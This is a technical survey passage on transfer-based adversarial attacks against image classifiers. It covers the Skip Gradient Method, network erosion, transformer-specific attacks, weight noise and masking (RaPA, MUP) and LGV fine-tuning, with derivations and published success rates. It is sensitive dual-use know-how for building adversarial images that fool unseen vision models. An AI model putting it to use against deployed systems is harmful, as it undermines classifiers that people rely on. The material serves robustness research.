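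Adversarially trained targets were harder to fool. In 2020, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SGM fooled three of them 20% to 32% of the time. TI, an attack that smooths the gradient across neighbouring pixels, fooled them 38% to 46% of the time, and combining the two raised the rate to 44% to 53%.

### The Skip Gradient Method as an average over sub-networks

SGM is deterministic and attacks a single network, but a short calculation shows that its gradient is the average gradient of a very large virtual ensemble.

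Suppose the attacker runs the whole source model forwards, and on the way back drops each branch independently, keeping it with probability p. One such member has the gradient

∂J/∂z_L · ∏ᵢ (1 + bᵢDᵢ)

The derivatives Dᵢ and the factor ∂J/∂z_L come from the forward pass, which is the same for every member, so only the switches bᵢ vary. The switches are independent and each appears in just one bracket. The average of the product is therefore the product of the averages, and the average of each switch is p:

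average gradient = ∂J/∂z_L · ∏ᵢ (1 + pDᵢ)

This is the SGM gradient with γ = p. In a real network the Dᵢ are matrices, and the step still holds as long as they are multiplied in the same order.

Two blocks are enough to check it. Let the branch derivatives be 2 and 3, let p = 0.5 and leave out the common factor. The four equally likely members have these gradients:

- both branches dropped: 1
- only the first kept: 1 + 2 = 3
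- only the second kept: 1 + 3 = 4
- both kept: 3 × 4 = 12

The four members' values, 1, 3, 4 and 12, have a mean of 20/4 = 5, and SGM gives the same result, (1 + 1)(1 + 1.5) = 5. With p = 0.2 the members are no longer equally likely, but their weighted mean, 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 + 0.04 × 12 = 2.24, still equals the SGM result, (1 + 0.4)(1 + 0.6).

On ResNet-50, one backward pass of SGM gives the mean gradient of all 65,536 ways of dropping branches. At γ = 0.2, the value Wu and colleagues used for ResNets, the average member keeps about three of the sixteen branches. A classifier missing that many branches in its forward pass would probably recognise very little. SGM drops branches only in the backward pass, so every member makes the same predictions as the source model, which avoids the usual trade-off between accuracy and diversity.

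The identity fails in several cases, the most important being ordinary stochastic depth, which also drops branches in the forward pass. Later branches then receive different activations and have different derivatives. Suppose z₀ = 1, the first branch adds 2z₀, the second adds z₁², and the output itself is the loss. With both branches running, z₁ = 3 and the branch derivatives are 2 and 6. Dropping branches only in the backward pass, each with probability 0.5, gives four equally likely gradients of 1, 3, 7 and 21. Their mean is 8, which matches SGM. If the forward pass drops them as well, the member without the first branch has z₁ = 1, so the derivative of its second branch is 2 instead of 6. Its gradient falls from 7 to 3, and the mean falls to 7.

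It also fails when the switches depend on each other. In the first example, keeping or dropping both branches together gives 1 or 12, with mean 6.5 instead of 5.

The identity applies to gradients averaged before the sign is taken, whereas a longitudinal ensemble takes the sign of each member's gradient separately. For example, branch derivatives of −3 and −4 at p = 0.5 give member gradients of 1, −2, −3 and 6. Their mean is +0.5, so SGM raises the pixel at every step, but I-FGSM on random members would raise it in half the steps and lower it in the other half.

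The last exception depends on scaling. Dropout divides the surviving activations by the keep-probability. If an attacker did the same with surviving branches, each switch would average 1, and the mean gradient would equal that of the unmodified source model. The same is true of the random skip scaling in ghost networks if it acts only on the backward pass, because its factors also average 1.

A random change to a network can therefore help by moving the average gradient or by spreading the members' gradients around it. SGM only moves the average, and its gains show that this can help a lot without any random sampling. Ghost networks leave the average roughly unchanged, apart from the effect of their changed forward pass, so their gains must come mostly from the spread and from that forward pass.

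### Dual-Stage Network Erosion

Dual-Stage Network Erosion, a method from 2022, does both. In a residual network each block computes

zₗ₊₁ = λₗ · (zₗ + γ · fₗ(zₗ))

where λₗ is a fresh random number near 1, as in skip erosion, and γ is a fixed factor below 1 that biases the block towards its skip. Both act on the forward pass as well as the backward pass. In networks that it treats as non-residual, the method has no γ, and it combines random scaling with dropout. The attack is a longitudinal ensemble, like the one built from ghost networks.

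Ghost networks scale only the skip connection, but here λ multiplies the whole block, so the gradient along every path through the network is multiplied by the same product of λs. This common factor is positive, so it doesn't change the gradient's sign, which is all a signed attack uses. The scaling can help only by changing the activations, which in turn changes the derivatives of the residual branches.

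The best bias factor in the 2022 tests was γ = 0.8 for all three ResNets, far milder than SGM's 0.2. A likely reason is that γ here also changes the forward pass. Shrinking the branches too far damages the classifier and makes its gradient less useful.

In those tests every attack used momentum, ten steps and ε = 16 on 5,000 ImageNet images. These are the 2022 transfer rates, averaged over eight normally trained networks other than the source:

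| Source model | Momentum alone | With ghost networks | With Dual-Stage Network Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 42.1% | 52.6% | 57.3% |
| Inception v4 | 53.2% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 56.1% | 65.7% | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.4% | 74.6% | 83.5% |

The running times were close: 923 seconds for momentum on ResNet-50, and 975 for each of the other two.

The bias towards skips may not account for all of the nine points that the method gained over ghost networks on ResNet-50, since Inception-ResNet v2 gained nearly eight points in 2022 without any γ. Tuning probably explains part of both gains, because the new method used the magnitudes that transferred best to a set of other networks, while the ghost networks kept the values that Li and colleagues had chosen by accuracy. A comparison with both methods tuned the same way would be more convincing.

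### Later tests of the Skip Gradient Method

In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), Wang, Mo and colleagues, some of whom were on the original SGM team, combined SGM with 35 other attacks. They also applied it to Inception v3, which has no skip connections. Each Inception block sends its input along four parallel routes with one, one, two and three convolutional layers, and they multiplied the gradient by γ for each of these layers. With γ = 0.6, PGD's transfer rate from Inception v3 rose from 29.7% to 45.4% on VGG-16 and from 29.6% to 44.9% on Inception v4. The gain seems to come from favouring short paths, of which a skip connection is the shortest.

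SGM improved targeted attacks, where ghost networks did poorly. In 2024 tests with 300 steps from ResNet-50, adding SGM to a standard targeted attack on the logits raised its success from 37.9% to 63.5% on VGG-16 and from 3.4% to 10.8% on the transformer ConViT-B. A plausible explanation is that SGM leaves the forward pass intact, so the surrogate still recognises the intended class as well as before.

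Adversarial training remained a good defence against SGM, which raised PGD's success rate on three adversarially trained models by only 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points in 2024. Against a defence that first removes noise from the image, SGM raised the rate from 11.8% to 29.5%.

Wang, Mo and colleagues also offered a proof, based on an earlier idea that an attack transfers better when it pushes an image away from the distribution of natural images. They showed that, for a model with two inputs and a single residual block, some γ below 1 aligns the attack with that direction at least as well as the ordinary gradient does. The proof assumes a particular loss and conditions on the block's derivatives, and it doesn't give a value for γ, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method.

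### Vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each block then runs an attention module, which passes information between tokens, followed by a small neural network called an MLP. The attention module and the MLP each have their own skip connection, so a transformer with 12 blocks has 24 branches that an attacker could drop or shrink.

SGM carries over directly to vision transformers. Within one block the gradient becomes (1 + γD_MLP)(1 + γD_att), so a path through both modules gets the weight γ². In 2024, Wang, Mo and colleagues used SGM with ViT-B as the surrogate and raised PGD's transfer rate from 16.3% to 21.0% on VGG-16 and from 26.0% to 32.6% on the transformer TNT-S. The gains were smaller than for convolutional networks. Across ten target models they were 1 to 7 percentage points, compared with mostly more than 10 when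 ResNet-50 was the surrogate. They also found that the results were highly sensitive to how much they shrank the attention gradient in particular.

An attention module multiplies the tokens' values by attention weights, which it also computes from the tokens, so the gradient normally flows back through both. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) introduces the Pay No Attention attack, which removes the gradient through the weights by treating them as constants. Like SGM, it leaves the forward pass unchanged. The paper also proposes PatchOut, which updates only a random subset of the image's patches at each step. PatchOut randomizes the image rather than the model, so it does not create new ensemble members.

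#### A classifier after every block

A transformer can also provide an ensemble without dropping anything. Many transformers carry a class token through all their blocks and apply the classifier only to that token, after the last block. The token stays the same size throughout, so the attacker can apply the same classifier after every block. A twelve-block transformer then gives twelve classifiers of increasing depth, and the attack raises the loss on all of them together. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) calls this a self-ensemble.

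These members differ in depth but are far from independent. The member that stops after block k shares its first k blocks with every deeper member, so the derivative of the first block appears in the gradients of all twelve members. The ensemble may therefore overfit to the early blocks, for the same reason that dropout near the output helps little.

The early members also tend to classify badly, because the classifier was trained only on the final block's token. The same paper therefore adds small modules trained to refine the tokens at each block. This still requires only one source model, but it also requires training images, which an attacker with a single leaked network may not have.

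#### Dropping and rearranging attention

An attention module runs several heads in parallel, each with its own table of weights, called an attention map. Randomly removing some heads is the closest method to stochastic depth that researchers have tested on transformers, though it removes only part of a branch, while stochastic depth removes the whole branch.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) compared dropout on the attention maps with a method that keeps the maps and makes them more varied. Attacks using dropout transferred less well. The paper attributes this to the useful information lost when a map is removed outright. Its full attack varies the maps and also mixes each token with its values from earlier steps, and this combination transferred best.

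An attacker could also permute the heads so that one head's attention map acts on another head's values. This deletes nothing, but each head learned its map and values together, so a permuted member might lose a lot of accuracy. There is little direct evidence on permuting heads. The closest well-documented test permutes the MLP's output instead, in an attack that starts from several models.

### Attacks that need several models

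In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) started with four separately trained transformers and made three random variants of each. The first variant drops each attention head with probability τ. The second multiplies every attention score by a random number from a range around s. The third shuffles the MLP's output features and mixes a share ρ of the shuffled version into the original.

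The method is "adversarial" because it chooses these numbers by testing attacks. For each variant, a search procedure called Bayesian optimisation tries fifty settings. It builds adversarial examples on the variant with each setting, measures how often they fool the other three transformers, and keeps the setting that transfers best. The search runs only once, on 4,000 images separate from the 1,000 used in the final test.

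The attack then uses all twelve variants and runs each one twice per step with fresh randomness. This takes 24 passes per step, compared with four for an ordinary ensemble of four models, and the measured computation was six times as large. The attack also gives more weight to surrogates whose loss is still low, and its steps are three times the usual size.

Cao and colleagues tested these parts separately and averaged over four basic attacks:

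| Four transformers with | Rate on transformers | Rate on convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| nothing added | 70.5% | 48.1% |
| random variants | 93.4% | 78.8% |
| larger steps | 87.1% | 65.5% |
| reweighting and larger steps | 89.2% | 66.9% |
| all three | 98.4% | 88.3% |

The variants clearly help, adding 21 points on convolutional networks even after the other two changes. The comparison with rival methods is harder to judge because SMER, the strongest of them, used the ordinary step size. It averaged about 94% on the transformers and 71% on the convolutional networks. With the same step size and no reweighting, the random variants did about as well as SMER on transformers and roughly 8 points better on convolutional networks. Larger steps helped the plain ensemble a lot, so they might have helped SMER too.

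Leaving out the MLP shuffle hurt more than leaving out either attention change. Cao and colleagues suggest that the two attention changes overlap, and that varying different parts of a network gives more diverse ensemble members than varying one part twice.

In the 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues put attacks that modify one model's forward or backward pass in a different class from attacks on several models, and compared each attack only with others in its class. In practice the line is less sharp, because a method that attacks one network may need others for tuning:

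| Method | Trained networks under attack | How its designers set its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Skip Gradient Method | one | transfer to a second network |
| Dual-Stage Network Erosion | one | transfer to other networks |
| Classifier after every block | one | no strength to set, but refinement needs training images |
| ViT-EnsembleAttack | four | transfer to the other three |

This matters least for SGM. Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that the best γ depends much more on the source model than on the target. They tuned γ for DenseNet-201 by attacking VGG-19, and the best value, 0.5, was also the best against SENet-154. An attacker with only a common ResNet can use a published value such as 0.2.

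The settings of ViT-EnsembleAttack are harder to adapt to a single surrogate. An attacker with one transformer could make the same three changes to it, but would have no other network on which to choose τ, s and ρ. They could instead choose them by the accuracy rule that Li and colleagues used for ghost networks. It is unclear how much of the method's gain would remain, because even the tests of each change on its own used all four transformers.

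## Noise and masks on the weights

Ghost networks and skipped branches change the signals inside the source model while it processes an image. An attacker can also change the trained weights without further training, either by adding a little random noise to all of them or by setting some of them to zero.

### Adding noise to every weight

Write ŵ for the full list of trained weights. The attacker makes member k by adding a separate random number to each of them:

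wₖ = ŵ + eₖ,  with each entry of eₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The noise level σ is the same for every weight in the network. The attacker can draw new noise at every step, which gives a longitudinal ensemble, or draw several noisy copies of the network per step and average their losses.

In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind ghost networks, call this attacking a Bayesian model. A Bayesian network replaces the single list of weights with a probability distribution over lists that fit the training data. Li and colleagues assume the simplest distribution, centred on ŵ with equal spread in every direction, because the attacker doesn't know how the target models' weights are spread and has no reason to prefer any direction.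 Without further training, only the centre of the distribution comes from data.

In a network with p weights, nearly every ensemble member lies about σ√p from the source model. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights, so at σ = 0.005 each member lies about 25 units from the source and about 36 units from any other member. Chance almost never produces a near-copy of the source, so σ alone determines how different the members are.

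### Too little noise and too much

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit adds up 512 inputs of size 1 and that its trained output is about 1. Independent noise on 512 weights shifts the output by a random amount with standard deviation σ√512, or about 22.6σ:

- At σ = 0.0005 the shift is about 0.01. The gradient changes sign only at pixels where it was almost zero, so all members push the image nearly the same way.
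- At σ = 0.005 the shift is about 0.11, enough to make the members disagree while the unit still does its job.
- At σ = 0.05 the shift is about 1.1, larger than the signal.

Each layer receives disturbed outputs from the one before and adds its own noise, so in a deep network the noise goes from harmless to ruinous over a short range of σ. The same σ also applies to all the weights, so noise that is mild for large weights can swamp small ones. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) found that only a narrow range of σ raised the transfer rate.

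### Tests of noise without training

In 2023 Li and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used every test image, a budget of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale and twenty steps of I-FGSM, and averaged over ten runs. Without any fine-tuning, the best noise level was σ = 0.012. These are the 2023 transfer rates to six other architectures:

| Target model | Source model alone | With weight noise |
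|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 37.51% | 52.30% |
| WRN-28-10 | 57.01% | 73.46% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 57.95% | 75.38% |
| DenseNet | 52.84% | 69.55% |
| PyramidNet | 12.70% | 19.61% |
| GDAS | 40.32% | 53.85% |
| Average | 43.06% | 57.36% |

The 14.3-point gain is for the best σ they tried, so an attacker who has to guess σ should expect a smaller gain. With one-step FGSM, the average rose by only 5.7 points in 2023, from 30.5% to 36.2%.

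The noisy copies stayed accurate. At σ = 0.009, the worst of the 100 copies in the 2023 test classified 90.59% of test images correctly, compared with 91.68% for the source model. In the same paper, first fine-tuning the source model to tolerate noise raised the I-FGSM average to 78.98%, but fine-tuning needs training data.

Noise also helped on ImageNet, again without fine-tuning. In 2023, Li and colleagues used it with a ResNet-50 source and a budget of 8 to raise I-FGSM's success rate from 39.2% to 66.7% on VGG-19 and from 15.6% to 31.0% on Inception v3.

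Gubri and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 and found smaller gains. They used a ResNet-50 to attack 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4 and fifty steps, drawing new weight noise (σ = 0.005) at each step. The noise raised the average transfer rate over eight target models from 23.1% to 31.4%. The gain in percentage points was largest on a separately trained ResNet-50 (45.3% to 60.6%) and smallest on Inception v3 (5.3% to 6.6%), but each rate rose by between a quarter and two fifths of its original value. Ghost networks did slightly better on every target and averaged 33.6%.

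The ResNets in the 2022 test contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using a mean and a variance stored during training. Noise on the weights shifts the activations, so the stored values no longer match them. To keep this from distorting the comparison, Gubri and colleagues recomputed these values for each noisy network by running a tenth of the training set through it. For ImageNet that is about 128,000 images per draw, or 6.4 million forward passes for fifty draws, while the attack on 2,000 images needed only 100,000 gradient computations. An attacker can reuse the fifty networks on later images, but recomputing the values requires images like the training set, which someone with only a single leaked network may not have.

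### Removing single weights

DropConnect, a training technique from 2013, sets random weights to zero, while dropout does this to random activations. Suppose a layer has two inputs, both equal to 1, and two outputs. The first output uses the weights 1 and 2, and the second uses 3 and 4, so the layer gives (3, 7). Dropping the second input removes the weights 2 and 4 together and gives (1, 3). Removing only the weight 2 gives (1, 7) and leaves the second output unchanged. In the last layer of ResNet-50, dropping one activation removes 1,000 weights at once.

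*RaPA* builds a targeted attack on this idea, named Random Parameter Pruning Attack. (One sentence of the paper calls it MCD, apparently an earlier name.) The attack starts from the clean image and repeats these steps:

1. Give every weight in the linear and normalisation layers an independent chance p of being set to zero. The surviving weights keep their values, without the rescaling that dropout uses.
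2. Apply a random transformation to the image and compute the gradient on the masked network.
3. Do this five times with five fresh sets of masks, and average the five gradients.
4. Update the image with momentum, clip it to the budget, and start again with new masks.

The published setting is 1,000 steps with a budget of 16, so the attack uses 5,000 different ensemble members on each image. The masking rate p is 0.05 for ResNet-50, 0.04 for DenseNet-121, 0.03 for CLIP (a model trained on images paired with text), 0.02 for Inception v3 and 0.01 for ViT.

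With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RaPA made five transformers and CLIP give the attacker's intended label 45.0% of the time on average. The next best attack, which mixes learned noise into the network's features, reached 33.3%. Against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2, RaPA succeeded 43.2% of the time and the next best attack 13.8%. RaPA brought no measurable improvement in untargeted attacks, where an older method already succeeded 98.2% of the time.

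RaPA's advantage also shrank when the attacker had several real networks. CFM, which mixes the features of clean images into those of the attacked image, reached 32.2% with ResNet-50 alone and 60.7% with five separately trained networks. RaPA reached 45.0% and 63.3%. CFM on five ordinary networks therefore beat RaPA on one masked network by almost 16 points, and masking all five added less than 3 points more.

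#### Which masks do the work

On ResNet-50, nearly all of RaPA's effect comes from the normalisation layers, which hold about 53,000 of the network's 25.6 million weights. Masking them alone gave an average success rate of 72.1% over sixteen targets, and also masking the network's only linear layer raised it to 72.4%. Masking the linear layer alone gave 41.1%, about what the image transformations achieve without masks. This fits the earlier finding that dropout near the output does little. Masking only the convolutional weights gave 65.1%.

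A normalisation layer multiplies each rescaled channel by one learned number and adds a second. When a mask zeroes the multiplier, the channel becomes constant and carries no information about the image. On a ResNet, RaPA therefore mostly switches off whole channels, which makes it more like dropout than its description as weight pruning suggests. In ViT, masking only the linear layers, which hold most of the weights, gave 63.9%, compared with 58.6% for masking only the normalisation layers.

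#### The over-reliance argument

To explain its method, *RaPA* scored each weight in the source model by how much the loss on an adversarial example depends on it, then deleted the top 0.5%. The success rate of examples made with DI, the random image transformation, fell from 98.2% to 16.0% on the source model, while that of RaPA's examples fell from 98.2% to 64.5%. Deleting the bottom 0.5% had almost no effect. Some of each drop probably reflects damage to the classifier, but the damage is of the same kind for every method, so the gap between 16.0% and 64.5% suggests that RaPA's examples depend less on a few weights.

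The paper also offers a formula for the average loss over random masks:

average loss ≈ L(θ) + ½ p(1 − p) · Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ θᵢ²

Here θᵢ is a weight and Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to it. The added sum penalizes heavy dependence on any weight. However, a mask also shrinks each weight by pθᵢ on average, which adds a first-order term to the loss. The paper drops this term because p is small, but this leaves a gap in the derivation, since the penalty it keeps is also proportional to p. Dividing the surviving weights by 1 − p would remove the first-order term, but RaPA does not do this.

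The measurements only partly support the argument. The paper computed how unevenly importance is spread over the weights, with 0 being perfectly even, and RaPA scored lowest, at 0.08. Admix, which blends in images of other classes, scored 0.12, and CFM scored 0.19. Yet CFM's examples succeeded almost twice as often as Admix's against the transformers, so spreading the reliance evenly is evidently not enough by itself.

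### Masking the least important weights

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), who are not the Yang group that used twenty surrogates, choose which weights to remove instead of drawing them at random. Their method, MUP, described in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters*, is based on the observation that networks have many unimportant weights, which an adversarial example may still overfit.

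The importance of a weight is the change in the loss when that weight becomes zero. Measuring this directly would take one forward pass per weight, so MUP estimates it with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line between the weight's present value and zero:

Vᵢ = |L(θ) − L(θ with θᵢ = 0)| ≈ |θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ|

A single backward pass gives the score of every weight. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.04 would score 0.02, and a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 3 would score 0.03, so the much smaller weight would count as more important. The estimate is rougher for large weights because it extrapolates linearly over a longer distance. It also assumes that each weight is the only one removed.

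At each step, MUP scores all the weights on the current image, zeroes the lowest-scoring fraction r, and computes the image gradient with the remaining weights. The mask is deterministic and changes between steps only because the image changes, so MUP does more to remove unimportant weights from the source model than to create a varied ensemble.

Yang and colleagues used r = 15% for Inception v3, 30% for Inception v4 and 25% for DenseNet-121. They tested on nine networks, six of them defended, with a budget of 16 and ten steps, and compared MUP with ghost networks on top of three attacks. SIM averages gradients over five scaled copies of the image, and TAIG-R over twenty noisy ones. These are the 2023 transfer rates, averaged over all targets except the source:

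| Source model | Basic attack | Alone | With ghost networks | With MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | MI-FGSM | 23.4% | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Inception v3 | SIM | 37.7% | 33.6% | 42.8% |
| Inception v3 | TAIG-R | 55.6% | 50.9% | 60.5% |
| Inception v4 | MI-FGSM | 23.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% |
| Inception v4 | SIM | 45.6% | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Inception v4 | TAIG-R | 61.4% | 49.5% | 66.6% |

In 2023, MUP gave steady gains of about 5 to 8 points. Ghost networks helped the weakest attack but lowered the average success rate of the stronger ones by 4 to 12 points. This loss came from the defended targets. Against undefended networks, ghost networks slightly raised SIM's success rate from Inception v3 and raised TAIG-R's from both sources.

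The choice of score mattered. When Yang and colleagues removed the weights with the smallest absolute values instead, TAIG-R gained nothing in 2023.

*RaPA* later tested MUP in targeted attacks, with the random image transformation RDI added to it. The paper's averages for convolutional targets count the source model itself, so the figures here leave it out:

| Source model | Targets | RDI alone | MUP | RaPA |
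|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | nine convolutional networks | 57.6% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | five transformers and CLIP | 9.2% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | nine convolutional networks | 33.8% | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | five transformers and CLIP | 5.3% | 16.1% | 40.3% |
| Inception v3 | nine convolutional networks | 9.3% | 21.8% | 64.7% |
| Inception v3 | five transformers and CLIP | 1.3% | 4.3% | 27.8% |

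MUP held up well as an addition to RDI, in a harder task than its designers had tried, but RaPA beat it everywhere.

MUP removes the least important weights because adversarial examples overfit them, while *RaPA* holds that the examples rely too much on the most important ones. But masking the most important weights at every step lowers the targeted success rate, from 42.0% with RDI alone to 36.7% when the top 0.01% are masked and 0.2% when the top 1% are masked. A random mask removes a few important weights at a time, and different ones on each draw, so every member of the ensemble still works as a classifier.

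### Cost, memory and settings

Yang and colleagues and *RaPA* both used ghost networks as a rival, as did Gubri and colleagues. Weight noise came out slightly behind ghosts in 2022, MUP came out ahead in 2023, and RaPA came out far ahead in 2025, at 72.4% against 29.7% on the same sixteen targets. This ranks the methods only loosely, because the budgets and goals differed, and *RaPA* did not test Gaussian noise. Their practical demands are easier to compare:

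| | Gaussian noise | RaPA | MUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient passes per step | one per noisy copy | five as published | one more than the basic attack |
| Extra memory | one random number per weight | masks for linear and normalisation layers | a score and a mask entry per weight |
| Main setting | σ, 0.005 to 0.012 in the 2022 and 2023 tests | p, 0.01 to 0.05 | r, 15% to 30% |

MUP's extra pass doubles the computation for MI-FGSM but adds only a fifth for SIM and a twentieth for TAIG-R. RaPA gains more from extra computation than the competing methods do. Going from 300 steps with one pass each to 500 steps with five passes each took about eight times the computation and raised its success rate by 15.9 percentage points.

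Memory is rarely a problem. For ResNet-50 the noise takes about 100 MB, and the attacker can run the members one after another, so only one set of activations is in memory at a time. MUP is awkward to run on a batch of images because each image needs its own mask, whereas the whole batch can share random masks and noise.

The masking methods tolerate a badly chosen setting better than noise does. For ResNet-50, RaPA peaked at p = 0.05 but beat its rivals by more than 2 points anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07. As p rose, the members' outputs differed more and their accuracy fell, the same trade-off that limits ghost networks. In the 2023 tests of MUP, the transfer rate rose with r, levelled off and then dropped sharply at about the same values of r for every target, so an attacker can tune r against any public network. The accuracy rule used for ghost networks may be a poor guide for noise,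 because in 2022, at the σ that transferred best, fifty noisy ResNet-50s together classified 76.17% of test images correctly, against 76.14% for the source model.

Gaussian noise depends least on the architecture because every network has weights, though networks with batch normalisation may need the refresh. The version of MUP that *RaPA* tested handles only convolutional networks. RaPA runs on both convolutional networks and transformers, and it also worked with recent large models as surrogates. With ConvNeXt V2-L, a convolutional network with 198 million weights, as the surrogate, RaPA succeeded 56.7% of the time against transformers, compared with 28.4% for CFM.

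## Collecting nearby models by brief further training

Noise and masks scatter the ensemble members at random around the trained weights. An attacker who has training images and some computing time can instead train the model for a few more epochs, or passes through the training data. This changes the weights, and copies saved along the way can serve as surrogates.

### LGV

In 2022, Gubri and colleagues built the best-known attack of this kind, LGV, short for "large geometric vicinity". It depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the weights. Normal training lowers the rate in stages so that the network settles. Their source model, a ResNet-50, had trained for 130 epochs at a rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs, which puts it at 0.00001 by the end. LGV raises the rate back to 0.05 and keeps it there:

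1. Start from the source model's weights.
2. Train for ten more epochs on the original training set, with the learning rate fixed at 0.05.
3. Save a copy of the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 copies.
4. Shuffle the copies.
5. At each step of I-FGSM, compute the gradient on the next copy alone, move the image and clip it to the budget. After the fortieth copy, go round again.

LGV's last step is a longitudinal ensemble, which uses one copy per attack iteration, so once the copies exist, the attack takes the same amount of computation as attacking the source model. Ghost networks are used the same way, but the attacker can keep generating new ones, while LGV has a fixed set of 40 copies.

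These are the transfer rates from the 2022 test that put weight noise slightly behind ghost networks:

| Surrogates | Separately trained ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Average of eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model alone | 45.3% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| Weight noise | 60.6% | 6.6% | 31.4% |
| Ghost networks | 63.9% | 6.8% | 33.6% |
| Average of the 40 LGV copies | 84.9% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
| LGV | 95.4% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

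Ghost networks and weight noise have similar success rates. In 2022 they differed by 3.3 points on ResNet-50 and by 0.2 points on Inception v3, where results varied by about a point between runs. Ghost networks scale sixteen skip connections and weight noise shifts 25 million weights, so where the random change is made seems to matter little. LGV's average success rate was more than double that of either method, but only a quarter of its adversarial examples fooled Inception v3. Attacks built on a ResNet-50 and models derived from it therefore still transfer poorly to a network of another design.

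LGV alone also beat every combination of momentum, random image transformations, ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method that Gubri and colleagues tried in 2022. The best combination had an average success rate of 57.4%. Adding momentum and image transformations to LGV raised its average to 81.6%. Adding ghost networks lowered LGV's success rate on all eight targets, by about 2 points on average. Adding the Skip Gradient Method lowered it on the ResNets but raised it on VGG-19 and the two Inception networks. Gubri and colleagues concluded that ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method take little compute but are poor substitutes for moving through the weights directly, though the gains on VGG-19 and Inception don't fit that conclusion very well.

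#### The copies one by one

On its own, each copy is a mediocre surrogate. In 2022, Gubri and colleagues attacked the 40 copies separately, and none was consistently better than the source model, which usually did better. A single ghost network had shown the same weakness. Further training at a high learning rate also lowers accuracy. In the 2022 work, the 40 copies voting together classified 70.83% of test images correctly, compared with 76.14% for the source model. The gain therefore comes from changing the copy between attack steps.

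Averaging the copies' weights into one network recovers part of that gain. Write g(w) for the image gradient at weights w, and w̄ for the average of the copies w₁ to w₄₀. Close to w̄, the gradient is roughly linear in the weights:

g(wₖ) ≈ g(w̄) + J · (wₖ − w̄)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the weights. Averaging both sides over all 40 copies makes the last term vanish, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The gradient of the averaged network is then approximately the average gradient of the ensemble. The Skip Gradient Method similarly uses one backward pass in place of many ensemble members.

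The approximation is loose here, since the averaged network reached 50.3% in 2022 and the separate copies reached 70.9%. The gap of about 20 points depends on things the formula leaves out, such as the curvature of the gradient and the change of network from step to step. Gubri and colleagues attribute the rest of the effect to a flatter loss and to the directions in which the copies spread. An attacker with room for only one network in memory could still use the average, which did far better than the source model.

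#### Learning rate and cost

The learning rate is LGV's most important setting, but a fairly wide range of rates works. In the 2022 tests, any rate between 0.01 and 0.1 gave reliable gains, which faded quickly below 0.005 and above 0.1. At a rate of 1, the transfer rate to ResNet-50 fell from 95% to 9%, and the surrogates' own accuracy fell from 67% to 33%. Weight noise works only within a narrow range of σ, so an attacker who has to guess the setting is better off with LGV.

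Ten epochs is less than 8% of the 130 needed to train the source model. Five epochs gave nearly the same results for most targets in 2022, and saving two copies per epoch instead of four made the results only slightly worse.

Ten epochs on ImageNet require a forward and a backward pass on each of about 12.8 million images. The attacker does this training once and can reuse the copies to attack any number of images. Weight noise also saves less compute than it might seem to, because refreshing the batch normalisation values for fifty noisy networks took half as many forward passes as LGV's training. LGV needs no refresh, since training updates those values.

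### Fine-tuning against the worst nearby weights

In 2023, Li and colleagues, who ran the "Bayesian" noise tests on CIFAR-10, instead used the extra training to move a central set of weights ŵ to a point where noisy copies of it work better. The attacker then samples noisy copies around that point.

The obvious objective is the average training loss over all the noisy copies, but estimating it means running many copies for every batch. Li and colleagues train against a single bad one instead:

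minimise over ŵ: the largest L(ŵ + Δw) with ‖Δw‖ ≤ λ

The allowed region is the set of points that are likely enough under the noise distribution. If the noise has equal spread in every direction, this region is a ball of radius λ.

Finding the worst point in a ball with millions of dimensions looks hopeless, so they treat the loss as a straight line near ŵ. The worst move then points along the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights:

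Δw* = λ · g / ‖g‖

With two weights, g = (3, 4) and λ = 1, the worst move is (0.6, 0.8), and the predicted rise in the loss is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the length of the gradient g. In general the predicted rise is λ‖g‖, so training minimises L(ŵ) + λ‖g‖, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its steepness.

The gradient of the penalised loss is g + HΔw*, where H holds every second derivative of the loss. For ResNet-50, H would have about 650 trillion entries. Li and colleagues avoid building it by comparing two gradients:

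HΔw* ≈ ( ∇L(ŵ + γΔw*) − ∇L(ŵ) ) / γ

Here γ is a small constant. Each batch needs two gradients, while LGV needs one, so their ten epochs take about twice as much computation as LGV's.

The published settings make this training harsh. On ImageNet, λ was 1, while the random noise that the attack later added to each weight had σ = 0.002. To first order, a random draw changes the loss by an amount with standard deviation σ‖g‖, and the worst move changes it by λ‖g‖, which is 500 times as much. This factor is only a rough guide, because random draws land further from the centre, at a distance of about 10, and curvature also affects the loss there.

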